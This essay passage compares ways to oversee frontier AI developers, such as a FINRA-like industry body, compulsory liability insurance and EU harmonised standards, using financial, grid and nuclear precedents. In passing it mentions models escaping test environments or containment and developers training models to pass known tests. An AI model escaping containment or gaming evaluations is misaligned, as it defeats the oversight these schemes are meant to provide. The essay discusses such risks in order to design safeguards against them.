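Thomas concedes that Congress could give a normal agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. But he argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator these features, while it has repeatedly given them to SROs. This is a decent practical argument, but it justifies the SRO as a way around legislators' habits, not as a better institution in principle. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that an "AI FINRA" puts too many different jobs under one vague label.

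### Google's version and its critics

In June 2026, Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling for a standards body modeled on FINRA. The table compares both proposals with Thomas's design.

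| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a frontier developer | 10²⁶ operations at first; the supervisor updates the test | The same at first; a federal standards agency or the FARO writes a replacement | Anyone whose model meets benchmarks that the body sets |
| Board | Independent majority | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
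| Supervisor | New agency built from CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government |
| Money | Levy on computing power | Industry | Mostly industry |
| Main check | Examinations and safety tests by the SRO's staff | Annual audits by outside firms | Review of up to 30 days before release |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Attestation to the FARO before release | Voluntary at first, then a condition of sale in the US |

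Under Google's plan, auditors would first check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. They would work from a standard set of documents, such as model cards, which are developers' technical summaries of their models. The developer could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Tests of the models would come later, once the FARO had settled on standards. Because each developer would hire its own auditor, the plan would bring back the shopping for leniency that a single SRO is supposed to end, unless the FARO policed the auditors closely.

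The industry body Hassabis proposes would test AI models directly. At first it would develop the tests with developers, who might then train their models to pass them. He therefore wants it to write secret tests as soon as it has the expertise. He also says it could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Competing verifiers couldn't do that, and companies that arranged a slowdown privately would risk breaking antitrust law.

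Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic broadly agree on outside testing before release and on a body that can restrict dangerous models. Agreeing was easy because nobody had yet settled what would happen to a company that failed the tests.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, accepts the self-regulatory organization as a reasonable form but doubts the funding and the tests. It compares industry funding to the payments banks made to credit rating agencies before 2008. The comparison is a bit unfair to FINRA, because a broker can't switch to a more lenient rival as those banks could. But even with a compulsory levy, the industry still has influence over the size of the budget and who spends it.

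They would therefore divide the work so that nobody who decides what "safe" means takes money from an AI company. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations, perhaps with the research organisation RAND covering national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology covering civil rights. Agreements would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to unreleased models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

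The objection about testing is harder to answer. Nguyen and his co-authors say there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models soon get nearly every question on a test right, results contain errors that nobody reports, and a certificate for one version is little evidence of how the next will perform. For now, they suggest certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring. That would reflect the state of the science, but it would leave little basis for the pass mark Hassabis proposes for selling a model in the United States. If an SRO imposed a bad test, it would apply to the whole industry.

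The body would also hold secrets of a kind that FINRA never has. Its early access to every frontier model would make it one of the world's best targets for spies, and some of its findings would need to be classified. The CFR paper calls for classification rules to be in place before the first such finding, because officials tend to widen secrecy when its limits are undefined.

### What Washington did in 2026

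In June, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model before release at the government's request. Both companies called the interventions excessive. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. By mid-July, the proposal had reached the White House chief of staff but not the president.

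The SEC is an odd choice because, although it knows more than any other agency about supervising SROs, it knows very little about biological weapons. Bloomberg's sources did not say what tests the new body would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do about companies that weren't yet listed on a stock exchange.

Officials circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO). In August, The Information reported that the order had stalled (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

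On 29 September President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a much lighter agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check this. An independent committee of the company's board will receive both sets of findings and make sure the problems are fixed.

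The accord is voluntary, and it names no common auditor or testing method. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the board committee ignores it, no outside body has the power to intervene. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Setting standards is one function of a self-regulatory organization, but the accord has no compulsory membership, inspectors or supervisor who can reject the standards.

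On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report should appear around the start of February 2027.

Congress may want something stricter. Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, though any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A week later, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would bypass an SRO and make developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for 30 days before release, which could be extended by another 30. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory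 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

### FINRA and the missing eighths

FINRA's history begins with the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of securities dealers register with the SEC and discipline their own members. Thousands of small dealers traded outside the stock exchanges, and the SEC didn't have the staff to watch them. Its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the industry to do most of the regulating while government kept a shotgun "behind the door". The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. Membership was formally voluntary, but members could refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other, so staying out was expensive. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983, and the NASD became FINRA in 2007 when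 it absorbed the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

The NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer who bought a share at $20 made 12.5 cents by selling it at $20⅛ and 25 cents by selling it at $20¼. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. They found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths in 70 of them, so the gap between buying and selling prices for those stocks hardly ever fell below 25 cents. Ordinary differences between stocks couldn't explain this, and Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

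Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Dealers in Microsoft and several other large stocks began using odd eighths almost at once, a change that is hard to explain innocently. The gap between buying and selling prices in those stocks fell by nearly half.

The SEC's 1996 report found that the NASD had failed to investigate and enforce its rules adequately, and that dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work. The resulting order imposed 14 undertakings, including more independent and public representation in the NASD's governance. The case fits poorly with Thomas's theory that members want their rivals scrutinised, because all the dealers profited from the wide spreads and so had little reason to complain.

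The case also shows why an SRO's information should reach outsiders. The NASD could see every quote, but two academics, Christie and Schultz, exposed the pattern using a set of market data. Under Google's plan, final audit reports would go only to the FARO, so outsiders could not expose a similar pattern in the AI industry.

FINRA's current board has 12 public governors, 10 from the industry and its chief executive. In November 2026 it asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff now control enforcement decisions. The sale resolved only part of the problem, because the SEC had also objected to the dealers' influence over their regulator, and FINRA's members still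 include the big dealers. Whatever the SEC decides, an AI SRO that copied FINRA's public majority would do well to have Congress write it into the statute, so that members couldn't ask an agency to remove it.

Joint ownership by rivals can also be slow and costly. FINRA and the stock exchanges together run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that regulators use to track trades. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the database. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* says the agency found the system difficult to administer with 29 owners, and that the system's running costs had reached nearly $250 million a year. An AI body would have fewer owners, but it would still have to get competitors to agree on expensive shared equipment.

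Brokerage is an encouraging precedent for dividing regulatory work between an industry body and a government agency, but a poor one for letting the industry regulate itself unsupervised. Steele (2026) takes a similar position in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, giving self-regulatory organisations (SROs) a narrow role subordinate to public oversight.

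### The blackout that made grid standards binding

American and Canadian utilities share an electricity grid, so one company's carelessness can cause blackouts for another's customers. After a blackout in the north-east in 1965, the utilities founded a reliability council in 1968. It later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). For almost four decades it wrote standards that utilities followed because their peers expected them to.

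This worked tolerably well while most utilities were regional monopolies, which could usually recover the cost of reliability from their customers. After regulators opened much of the industry to competition in the 1990s, a utility could undercut its rivals by spending less on reserves or maintenance. NERC's leaders saw the problem and asked Congress for enforceable rules several years before the disaster.

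On 14 August 2003, power lines belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, sagged into trees that it hadn't trimmed. An alarm system in its control room had failed, so the operators didn't realise what was happening. The blackout spread across eight states and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. American and Canadian investigators found several violations of standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), but NERC couldn't fine anyone for them.

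Congress responded in 2005 by authorising an electric reliability organisation under FERC's supervision. NERC became that organisation, and its first binding standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

Binding rules didn't end every delay. After power plants froze in the south-west in 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better protection against cold but left most of the work to voluntary guidance. Plants in Texas froze again in February 2021, and more than 200 people died in the storm and its blackouts. Binding rules on preparing plants for cold weather took effect only in 2023. An industry body is likely to be slowest where a rule would cost most of its members money, and FERC can only send a weak standard back and ask for another. This is a good argument for Thomas's idea of a supervisor that can write the rule itself.

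The White House accord resembles NERC before 2003, except that its signatories are already competing hard.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The best case for industry oversight comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors realised that a second accident at any of their plants might end the whole industry. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this shared risk.

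Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other plants. They spend about two weeks watching people work, and they recognize the usual excuses because they have made them at their own plants. The team gives the plant a grade and a confidential list of faults. Once a year, the chief executives meet in private and learn how each other's plants scored. According to Rees, embarrassment in front of the only people who fully understand the job motivated executives in a way that government paperwork hadn't.

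Peer pressure did not always work without government action. INPO spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment of its management, which helped to force out the top executives soon afterward.

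The industry's performance improved. The average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980 and less than twice a year by the early 1990s. US reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every operator joined, leaving no similar American plants for comparison. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at the plants, and operators gained experience. About two-thirds of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when INPO was already a decade old. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) associates a 10 per cent gain in operating efficiency with the sale of plants to competitive companies and their concentration under fewer owners. Output is also an imperfect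 measure of safety, since an operator can raise it for a while by putting off repairs.

INPO can also miss things. In 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. The damage had taken years to form, and neither INPO's visitors nor the NRC's resident inspectors had caught it. INPO probably deserves a fair share of the credit for safer plants, but its share can't be measured from the record.

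### What frontier AI shares with these industries

Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power did, and the heads of half a dozen developers could easily know which of them was cutting corners. The developers also share a reputation to some extent. In the summer of 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's models and within weeks was pressing OpenAI about its own. A catastrophe at one developer would almost certainly lead to harsh laws for the rest.

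However, a small membership makes punishment harder. FINRA can expel one broker out of 3,000, and the broker's customers will find another. An AI SRO that suspended one of six developers would take away a tool that millions of people use and give that developer's customers to the other five, some of which would sit on its board. The suspended company would challenge the decision in court on those grounds.

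Nuclear operators also had less to lose by being candid than AI developers do. Most served separate regions when they founded INPO, so one could share a better way to maintain a pump with every other plant without losing customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, and how they train and monitor their models is often a trade secret. A reactor that keeps shutting down loses money, so its owner has a commercial reason to fix it, whereas a longer safety test mostly delays an AI product. Unlike AI developers, US nuclear operators have also never had to worry about losing customers to Chinese competitors.

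INPO could compare nuclear plants by counting their unplanned shutdowns. If the CFR paper is right about the state of testing, an AI self-regulatory organization would start without any measure that good. Compulsory reporting of near misses, such as a model getting out of its test environment, might eventually provide one.

The most serious gap is that AI has no regulator as powerful as the NRC, which can close a nuclear plant. Thomas would create one, but while Congress considers it, he would also let the president sponsor a voluntary body of developers, with government contracts as the reward for following its standards. Hassabis would also start with voluntary reviews, and both expect binding rules to follow. NERC's standards were voluntary for 39 years and became binding only after a blackout across eight states.

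## Insurers as safety overseers

If a licensed verifier or an industry body wrongly passes a dangerous model, other people pay for the damage. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) proposes that whoever verifies the model should pay instead. Frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance, and their insurers would do the verifying. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, as it could for a lenient IVO, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money.

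### How a policy becomes a set of safety rules

Weil's scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Government sets the minimum cover that a developer must carry. It also checks that insurers are solvent and deal fairly, as it does for other kinds of insurance.
2. The insurer sets a price using what it can observe, such as the computing power behind a model, its test results and how widely customers use it. It can hire outside evaluators to help. It charges more when it can't tell how risky a system is, so a developer can cut its bill by making its models easier to examine.
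3. The policy sets conditions. An insurer might, for example, refuse to cover a developer that runs cybersecurity tests without isolating them from the internet.
4. The insurer keeps watching during the year, because its money is at risk until the policy ends. It can demand repairs as a condition of further cover.
5. A major change means a new assessment and a new price. Weil's examples are a new frontier training run, a release of the model's files to the public, and capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. The existing policy covers ordinary updates.

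Unlike Ball's proposal, Weil's leaves developers legally liable. Weil also wants them to bear part of each loss themselves so that they have a reason to be careful.

Oversight by insurers depends on the courts, because an insurer pays only what its client owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability. If the law holds only the fraudster responsible for fraud committed with a chatbot, the insurer has no reason to reflect that risk in the developer's premium.

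Whether insurers reduce harm also depends on the kind of liability they cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers can save money either by preventing harm or by helping clients avoid blame for it. He prefers strict liability, which makes a developer pay whether or not it was careless and so leaves lawyers less to argue about. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability makes people pay twice, since many victims already have health insurance and businesses pass the cost of liability cover on to customers. This objection is fair for everyday injuries but matters less for catastrophes, which existing policies mostly exclude.

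### What a premium can and can't do

Suppose Tern, the hypothetical developer used to illustrate Ball's scheme, must carry $1 billion of cover. Its insurer estimates a 2 per cent chance each year that Tern's coding agent will break into other companies' systems and do $200 million of damage. The expected loss is therefore $4 million a year. The insurer adds 50 per cent for costs, profit and uncertainty, so this risk raises the annual premium by $6 million.

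Better containment would cost Tern $1 million a year. It would halve the chance of a break-in and take $3 million off the premium, so Tern buys it without any official telling it to.

Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage, of which the insurer would pay at most $1 billion. A second safeguard that limited the damage to $50 billion would be worth an average of $50 million a year to the public. But the insurer would still pay $1 billion if the catastrophe happened, so the premium wouldn't change.

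| Risk | Chance per year | Damage | Insurer pays | Expected payment per year | Part of premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 2% | $200 million | $200 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Break-in, with containment | 1% | $200 million | $200 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Catastrophe, with second safeguard | 0.1% | $50 billion | $1 billion | $1 million | $1.5 million |

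A safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe, rather than its size, would do slightly better, cutting the premium by $750,000. If it cost $10 million a year, Tern would have no financial reason to buy it, although the public would gain five times its cost.

Weil accepts that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. That oversight would require officials to understand frontier models, which makes the scheme less simple than he claims.

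Trout also argues that insurance puts more money behind court judgments. This is true of small developers but less true of the largest ones. He estimates that any one company can assemble at most about $20 billion in cover, while Alphabet and Microsoft each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. In 2025 he thought a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt Anthropic, which then had annualised revenue of about $2 billion. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

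For the largest developers, the better argument is that an insurer charges them a premium this year for a remote loss. Trout thinks this would help because technology founders tend to be overconfident and competition for customers rewards haste. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that would benefit from more AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research.

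### Boilers, wiring and reactors

Weil's precedents are respectable, but each of them involved more than insurance.

Weil credits insurers with building the inspection system for steam boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, is close to what he has in mind, because it both inspected boilers and paid if they burst. But owners could choose not to buy insurance. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote compulsory boiler rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code, which many states wrote into law. Weil gives no figures on how many explosions the insurers' inspectors prevented. Boilers were also unusually well suited to oversight by insurers, because there were many of them and they burst often enough for inspectors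 to learn what to look for.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Fire insurers backed it because they paid for fires caused by bad wiring. The laboratory didn't insure buildings itself, so it is a precedent for insurers hiring outside evaluators rather than doing the evaluations themselves.

Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests, and people still trust its mark, which seems to count against Weil's argument. He replies that people who buy a kettle want one that won't burn them, whereas a rogue AI model may attack a company that never dealt with its developer. A faulty kettle can also harm outsiders, though, by burning down the flat next door. And federal workplace rules require approved equipment whether or not the buyer cares about safety, so UL's present success owes something to law as well as to careful customers.

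The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the most relevant precedent, but also the one that most needs qualifying. Weil cites it to show that insurers could price the risk of reactors before any had melted down. Trout notes that at first nobody would insure nuclear plants, and that insurers and operators insisted on a government backstop. The insurers' pools offered $60 million of cover per plant, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress capped liability at the total, giving nuclear operators the kind of favour Weil wants to deny AI developers.

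He also admires the Act's retrospective assessments. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of every other licensed reactor must contribute. Congress added the assessments in 1975. For nearly two decades before that, taxpayers rather than other operators provided the backup to private insurance.

The pool that covers American reactors today, American Nuclear Insurers, behaves like a regulator. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases each plant's premium on what the inspectors find. But insurance didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. The pools had been in business for 22 years by then, and afterward the operators still felt they needed INPO.

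### Do insured companies become safer?

Economists traditionally worry that insurance makes people careless because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem they call moral hazard. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can more than offset this carelessness, and sometimes regulate better than governments do. Insurers collect detailed information about risk and lose money if they use it badly.

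Ben-Shahar and Logue's evidence is mostly a list of what insurers do. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they describe product-liability insurers that review designs and quality controls, and pollution insurers that send engineers to inspect landfills. Car insurers fund a crash-testing institute and have often given drivers a 20 per cent discount for fitting an anti-theft tracking device. Home insurers charge less for hurricane-resistant roofs. The example closest to a measured result is workers' compensation, where insurers raise premiums for employers with bad accident records. They cite evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms.

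Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that these examples prove much less than they seem to. If insurance makes a factory owner careless and the insurer's inspections make him careful again, the inspections have only offset the carelessness that the insurance caused. Competition also discourages prevention. An insurer that spends money making a client safer may lose the client to a rival, which can offer a lower price because the risk has fallen.

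Trout collects studies that support the sceptics. One found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. Another found that insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them on avoiding lawsuits. Cyber insurers have hired lawyers who buried damaging information. Police insurance is another example. In 2016, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* suggested that insurers could charge more to police departments that don't record interrogations, but its author knew of no insurer that did so.

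Some legal scholars think insurers can even gain from danger. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) argue that when insurers pay ransoms, they finance more hacking, which leads to more insurance sales.

Part of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with government regulators, while Abraham and Schwarcz compare insured companies with uninsured ones. An insurer could inspect factories better than an underfunded agency does and still leave its clients no safer than they would be without insurance.

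The results also vary with the kind of risk. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies pollute more, or at best helped a little, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents. One study found that American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer. Insurers also try harder when they have a few large clients, and even the sceptics agree that specialised insurers can be effective. Frontier AI would give insurers few clients and could support a specialised insurer, so insurance looks more promising there than for police work or discrimination claims.

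### What insurers sell in 2026

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Weil reports that Lloyd's underwriters now back policies against chatbot errors, and that some cyber policies cover deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. A post from the Institute for Law & AI lists several start-ups in the field, including AIUC, Armilla, Testudo and Vouch.

AIUC combines insurance with AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents, so an audit against the standard can help a company get cover. As Trout, Dattani and Kvist note in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, one of AIUC's founders used to work at Anthropic and another sits on the board of the evaluation group METR. Those ties bring expertise that ordinary insurers lack, but they also connect AIUC to an industry whose companies it might have to refuse to insure.

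Large insurers, by contrast, have been pulling back from covering AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports, citing the Financial Times, that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought official permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has prepared exclusions for generative AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat mainly to insurers' inability to see which models their clients run or whether the safety controls those clients describe exist.

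Most of this cover is for ordinary losses, such as those caused by a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong price. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The market is therefore developing fastest for the risks that least need Weil's scheme.

### Pricing without a history of losses

There is little data on frontier AI accidents, but Weil argues that insurers have never waited for perfect records. They covered satellites before enough had failed to produce statistics, and they sold cyber insurance while the data was still coming in. They need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and they can set it high.

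Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic about cyber insurance in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). In a later post for the Institute for Law & AI, they explain that most victims had no duty to report ransomware or espionage, and kept quiet to protect their reputations. Insurers therefore began with data breaches, which state laws required companies to disclose. Insurers later built up their own records, but attackers kept changing their methods.

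Cyber insurers learned to make money. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced the overall risk well, helped by policies that excluded many catastrophes.

Weil's reply shows that insurers could sell AI cover, but it doesn't show that their prices would reward safer developers. An insurer can price a whole market correctly without knowing which of its clients are careful. It can charge by size and industry, so that careful clients subsidise reckless ones. This keeps the insurer solvent but does little for safety.

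Insurers can partly get around this by requiring particular precautions. Cyber insurers often insist that clients use a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, and an AI insurer could insist on known defences against attacks that trick a model into following hidden instructions. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents would also help, since unreported incidents held back cyber insurers.

### Losses too large to insure

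Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion and accepts that no private fund could cover an AI disaster on that scale. His first answer is that many precautions prevent both small and large harms. Stronger containment would have helped against the attack on Hugging Face, and it would also help against a model that escaped and attempted something more harmful. This argument is persuasive for containment and for security against theft, but weaker for precautions such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, because they prevent few of the everyday losses that determine premiums.

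He also suggests making every frontier developer contribute when one of them causes a catastrophe, as nuclear operators must. This would give each company a reason to watch its rivals. However, the nuclear scheme spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors. Six AI developers would each owe nearly $17 billion for a $100 billion disaster, and some might go bankrupt. He suggests a government backstop too, which would compensate victims but wouldn't make anybody more careful unless officials charged developers for it according to their risk.

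Weil's most original answer, also proposed in *Your AI Breaks It?*, is to punish near misses. If a developer does modest harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In the Tern example, the catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million a year, so if near misses occur once a century, each would have to cost Tern about $10 billion. If the near miss did $50 million of actual damage, the award would be 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple are constitutional. The idea makes economic sense, but American courts could probably apply only a weak version of it.

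Trout would address the problem through the terms of the insurance requirement. It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, with at least $2 billion of cover and no exclusions for weapons or infrastructure. He would also forbid developers to buy the policy from a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. Alphabet and Microsoft both have captives, and a captive is unlikely to be stricter than the company that owns it.

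It is hard to find an insurer to sell such cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of it to cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year, and the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. He therefore wants government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly if developers don't form one.

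Either way, there would probably be only one insurer. Weil's scheme relies on insurers competing to price risk accurately, while Trout's gives up that competition to get catastrophes insured at all. A mutual would also look much like the industry body in Thomas's blueprint, except that the mutual's members would share the cost of one another's accidents. Weil says Congress could adopt his idea by amending the FRONTIER Act, but if Trout is right about the market, the amendment would also have to create the insurer.

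## Public rules met through private standards and certificates

Under Weil's proposal, insurers would choose for themselves which precautions to demand from a developer. In European product law, by contrast, legislators set broad safety requirements, private committees supply the technical detail, and certifiers check some of the riskier products. The European Union has used this method since 1985 and extended it to artificial intelligence in 2024.

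### From a legal requirement to a product on sale

An electric kettle shows how the system works:

1. EU legislators state an essential requirement. A kettle must not reach temperatures that could hurt people, but the law doesn't give a figure.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a recognised private standards organisation for a standard. The main ones are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies.
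3. A committee of experts writes the standard, with a maximum temperature for the handle and a way to measure it. Outsiders can comment on the draft.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains for AI. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A manufacturer that follows this harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume that the kettle meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.
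6. The manufacturer tests the kettle, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. For a pacemaker, it would first need a certificate from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated for the job.
7. National authorities can test kettles on sale, order recalls and impose fines.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that ignores one has to prove by other means that its product is safe. Most companies therefore follow the standard, which gives the committee that writes it considerable power.

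### What the AI Act does with this system

The AI Act uses this method for "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups: AI safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Providers of both must manage risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no percentage, so the standards have to explain how to choose and test one.

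| AI product | Who assesses it before sale? |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| Face-recognition software | The provider, if it fully follows harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Software that reads medical scans | Usually a notified body, as part of its check on the device |
| General-purpose model | The provider, under the Commission's supervision |

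Most providers of AI for sensitive uses may assess for themselves whether their systems comply. A company that sells hiring software compiles the technical documentation, decides that the software complies and registers it in an EU database. If that decision is wrong, the company risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators limited the role of notified bodies because the existing certifiers knew a lot about product safety but little about AI. Their concern was reasonable, but as a result nobody outside the company has to examine a hiring tool before employers use it to screen applicants.

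Frontier models mostly fall outside this system because a separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for that chapter, with comments from developers, academics and campaign groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models set their own criteria for acceptable risk, test their models against those criteria and report to the Commission's AI Office.

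The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and that the Commission hasn't yet requested one for general-purpose models. A developer that follows the code could therefore still breach the law. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026, and it can appoint outside experts to evaluate the models. For now, oversight of frontier developers is closer to supervised self-regulation than to the checks required for a pacemaker.

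### The case for standards

The European design is appealing because politicians remain responsible for the political choices. Voters can find out who decided that hiring software must not discriminate, while people who build such software work out how to test it. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market divides the work similarly, but a European committee writes one standard for the whole market, so a company can't switch to a more lenient one. The committee can also update a test without amending the law, and small companies get instructions instead of guessing what "appropriate" means.

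In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) prefer voluntary private standards to direct regulation. They accept that a perfect system would be democratic, expert and fast, but argue that these qualities conflict. Democratic procedures take time, for example, and the people who know most about AI often have interests of their own. They therefore compare standards with regulation as it works in practice, and find standards better at drawing on expertise, adapting to change and working across borders. Companies can ignore voluntary standards, and industry can capture the committees that write them, but Mueller and Yoo think good procedures and government support can keep these problems manageable.

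Standards govern the internet and mobile networks well, but this precedent is less encouraging for AI safety than it looks. A phone that doesn't follow the network's standard can't make calls, so its maker has every reason to comply. An AI developer that ignores a standard on testing for biological-weapons risks, by contrast, saves money and still has a working product. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, draw the same distinction: companies readily adopt standards for connecting products, but usually need an incentive to adopt standards that protect other people.

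Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about standards for harmful bias in large language models. The experts respected the international standards organisations' procedures but said that few companies adopt their AI standards. One reason is that industry groups and government institutes already publish guidance and tests that serve much the same purpose. An ISO document on unwanted bias doesn't deal specifically with language models, so it isn't clear how well its methods apply to them.

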